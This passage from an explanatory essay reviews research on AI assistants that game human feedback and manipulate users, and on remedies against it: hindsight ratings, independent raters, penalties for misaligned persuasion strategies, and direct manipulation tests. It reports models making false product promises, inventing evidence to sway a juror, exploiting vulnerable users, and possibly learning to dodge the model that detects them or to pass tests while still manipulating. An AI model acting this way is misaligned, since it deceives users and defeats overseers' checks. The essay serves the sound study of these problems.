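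Long conversations weaken the bound too. If a quantiliser with $q=0.1$ chooses each reply separately, a harmful sequence of three replies can become up to $10^3=1{,}000$ times as likely. To keep the factor at ten, the quantiliser would have to choose among whole conversations. These limits apply to every way of gaming a score, but they only restrict how much more often an agent uses each one.

### Waiting for the consequences

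In the earlier warranty example, a misleading promise earned less reward when the rating was delayed until the insurer had decided the claim. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a training method. After a conversation, a simulated user acts on the assistant's advice, for example by buying a television. A second model, the world model, simulates the outcome, and an evaluator rates the conversation only after that. The assistant's false claims can raise the user's expectations, but they are not part of the world model's account of what happened.

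The researchers tested this with a shopping assistant. They scored the user's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed a requirement, such as having an 8K screen. If the product met the requirement, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A large language model played the user, the world and the evaluator.

When Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate ratings, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. With ratings given after the simulated outcome, the average rating was only 0.41, but true utility was 0.18. True utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the assistant's own, less accurate model simulated the outcomes.

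They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Participants questioned a chatbot about products whose features they could not see, decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after outcomes |
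|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost equal, so a company that looked only at them would have no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. This is good evidence from real people about the finished chatbots, although a simulated evaluator provided the feedback used to train them.

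Liang and colleagues also prove that a longer wait brings judgements closer to the true long-run value. Suppose each later step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, and rewards vary over a range of width $D$. Judging after $N$ steps then misstates the difference between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}D}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $D=1$, the limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. But the proof assumes that the person's underlying preferences stay the same. Waiting exposes beliefs that events contradict and benefits that never arrive, but it does not help with the tenant who now expects damp walls.

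People may also learn too little to correct their ratings. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no new information, so a chatbot that wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase could keep its rating. The booking assistant described earlier could do the same by persuading people not to travel.

The MONA paper objects to hindsight feedback because it rewards actions for their real or simulated outcomes, which lets an agent learn strategies that the overseer would not have approved in advance. Its experiment with the fixed loan decision-maker supports this concern. But the shopping experiment shows that judging in advance can reward false promises. Hindsight feedback seems better suited to a single conversation about a product the buyer can later inspect. The objection is stronger when an agent takes many steps that nobody follows, because a good outcome may then hide how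 the agent achieved it.

### Raters who are not the users

A company can also have independent raters judge an assistant's replies, so the assistant is no longer rewarded for changing users' tastes. If the company chooses the raters, the assistant cannot raise its average rating by driving dissatisfied users away. It can still exploit blind spots that the raters share with the users, and a persuasive reply may mislead both groups.

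Adding more raters does not necessarily solve this. In the disputed human study by Wen and colleagues, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% after training in one set-up. Suppose three such evaluators judged each answer separately and the company went with the majority. They would accept about 45% of wrong answers from the original model but 79% from the trained one. Once the average evaluator accepts more than half of the wrong answers, voting increases the share accepted, because the mistaken evaluators usually outnumber the others.

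Independent raters therefore need information that the assistant did not select. Someone judging a reply about a warranty should read the warranty, and someone judging a booking should check whether a ticket exists. Such checks would have caught the false booking claims, but they would be less useful for judging advice about a friendship, because only the user knows much of what matters.

### Penalising manipulation during training

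Training a model to persuade is a severe test of these remedies, because the model is rewarded for influence itself. In an October 2026 study, Wei and colleagues used trial records from London's Old Bailey court. A language model acted as prosecutor and had three turns to convince a juror, played by another model, to convict. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction. The prosecutor was supposed to use only evidence from a fixed list, so the researchers could identify claims it had made up.

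Before this training, one of the two main models, Qwen3-4B, moved a sceptical juror from 10% to 59% on average. After 100 training steps, it moved the juror to 96%. Invented claims increased from about one per game to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims in two situations they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutritional advice.

Wei and colleagues looked for 42 persuasion strategies. They classed 11 as misaligned, such as misrepresenting evidence or pressuring the juror to change a belief. Several misaligned strategies were among those most strongly associated with belief change, but so were some acceptable ones, including logical argument. The reward did not depend on which kind the agent used.

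They then tried several remedies:

- Instructions that described acceptable and unacceptable strategies reduced the misaligned ones by 6.2% in Qwen3-4B and 13.8% in the larger Qwen3-8B before persuasion training. Clean example conversations gave reductions of 16% to 45%. These gains diminished once the models trained for belief change alone, even though the models' written reasoning showed that they knew which strategies the instructions prohibited.
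- A penalty of 0.3 for each misaligned strategy had a larger effect. After 200 steps, it had reduced misaligned strategies by 56.7% in the smaller model and 55.3% in the larger one. Persuasion still improved, but only by about a quarter.
- Combining the penalty with instructions and clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini gave the best results. Misaligned strategies fell by 72.1% and 60.5%, while the average change in belief rose by 31.0% and 48.5%.
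- Training the models to recognise invented claims made them almost perfect at the recognition task, but they used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

The last result is surprising because the models had become worse at recognising claims they had made up during persuasion training, so some of their false claims may have been mistakes rather than lies. But teaching a model to recognise false claims gives it no reason to avoid making them if they still earn reward.

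The penalty worked better against pressure than against distortion. Pressure often shows in the wording, but detecting a distortion requires comparing a claim with the evidence. The same language model imposed the penalties and counted the misaligned strategies afterwards, so the prosecutor may have learned to avoid what that model detects. A separate judge, or people checking a sample against the trial records, could measure how much of the improvement was real. The juror was also a model, so the study does not show which strategies would persuade human jurors.

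### Testing for manipulation directly

A developer can test for manipulation instead of inferring it from approval. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in which people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India talked with an AI about public policy, finance and health. It separately measures how often the model uses manipulative techniques (propensity) and how much the conversation changes people's beliefs and behaviour (efficacy). Some decisions had real stakes, so the experiments did not rely only on what participants said they would do.

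A model can score high on propensity and low on efficacy if it uses crude pressure that changes nobody's mind. It can also score high on efficacy without manipulating anyone, by presenting good evidence that changes many minds. A developer who measured only belief change would mistake this evidence-based persuasion for manipulation. The study therefore also examines whether particular manipulative techniques are associated with particular changes in participants.

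Results from one situation may not apply to another. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six leading language models in 13,590 scenarios across six environments. In one, a model sold a product with known defects to a scripted buyer, who asked five factual questions. In another, models bargained over tokens and could lie about how much they valued them. The researchers varied whether the instructions allowed manipulation, how much the model stood to gain and how useful manipulation would be.

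When the models were ranked by manipulation in each of the first five environments, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.055, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship. The models that shifted beliefs most in a debate tended to be less misleading in sales, with a correlation of −0.54. A good result in one environment therefore gave a developer almost no information about a model's behaviour in another.

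The causes also differed. The usefulness of manipulation mattered most when models could misstate facts, while instructions and incentives mattered more when models could misrepresent their intentions or take manipulative actions. Zaman and colleagues predicted the second pattern for a sixth environment before running it, and the prediction held for all six models. In that environment, a model sorted a user's emails under a hidden instruction that discouraged it from passing on certain complaints.

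These correlations are tentative because, with only six models, one or two changes of rank can alter them considerably. The environments also measure different things, including lies about value, changes in jurors' beliefs and contributions to a shared fund. A selfish player who contributes little is not necessarily manipulative, so some of the disagreement between rankings may reflect the choice of measures. This is also a reason not to reduce a model's manipulativeness to a single score.

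Direct tests can catch a model hiding an email or making a false claim about a product, even when users are satisfied. An hour-long experiment with people can detect an immediate change in belief, but it cannot reveal an influence that builds up over a year of daily conversations. To find such effects, researchers would have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who used a different assistant or none.

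Tests can also miss behaviour that depends on a particular kind of user, as standard benchmarks did when Williams and colleagues trained models to exploit 2% of users. Test conversations should therefore include the kinds of users the model learned from. To find out whether feedback training caused the manipulation, a developer can run the same scenarios on the model before and after that training. A comparison model given the same amount of a different kind of training would help rule out other causes. If the developer then adjusts the model until it passes, they must keep some scenarios out of that process, or the model may learn to do well on the test while still manipulating people elsewhere.
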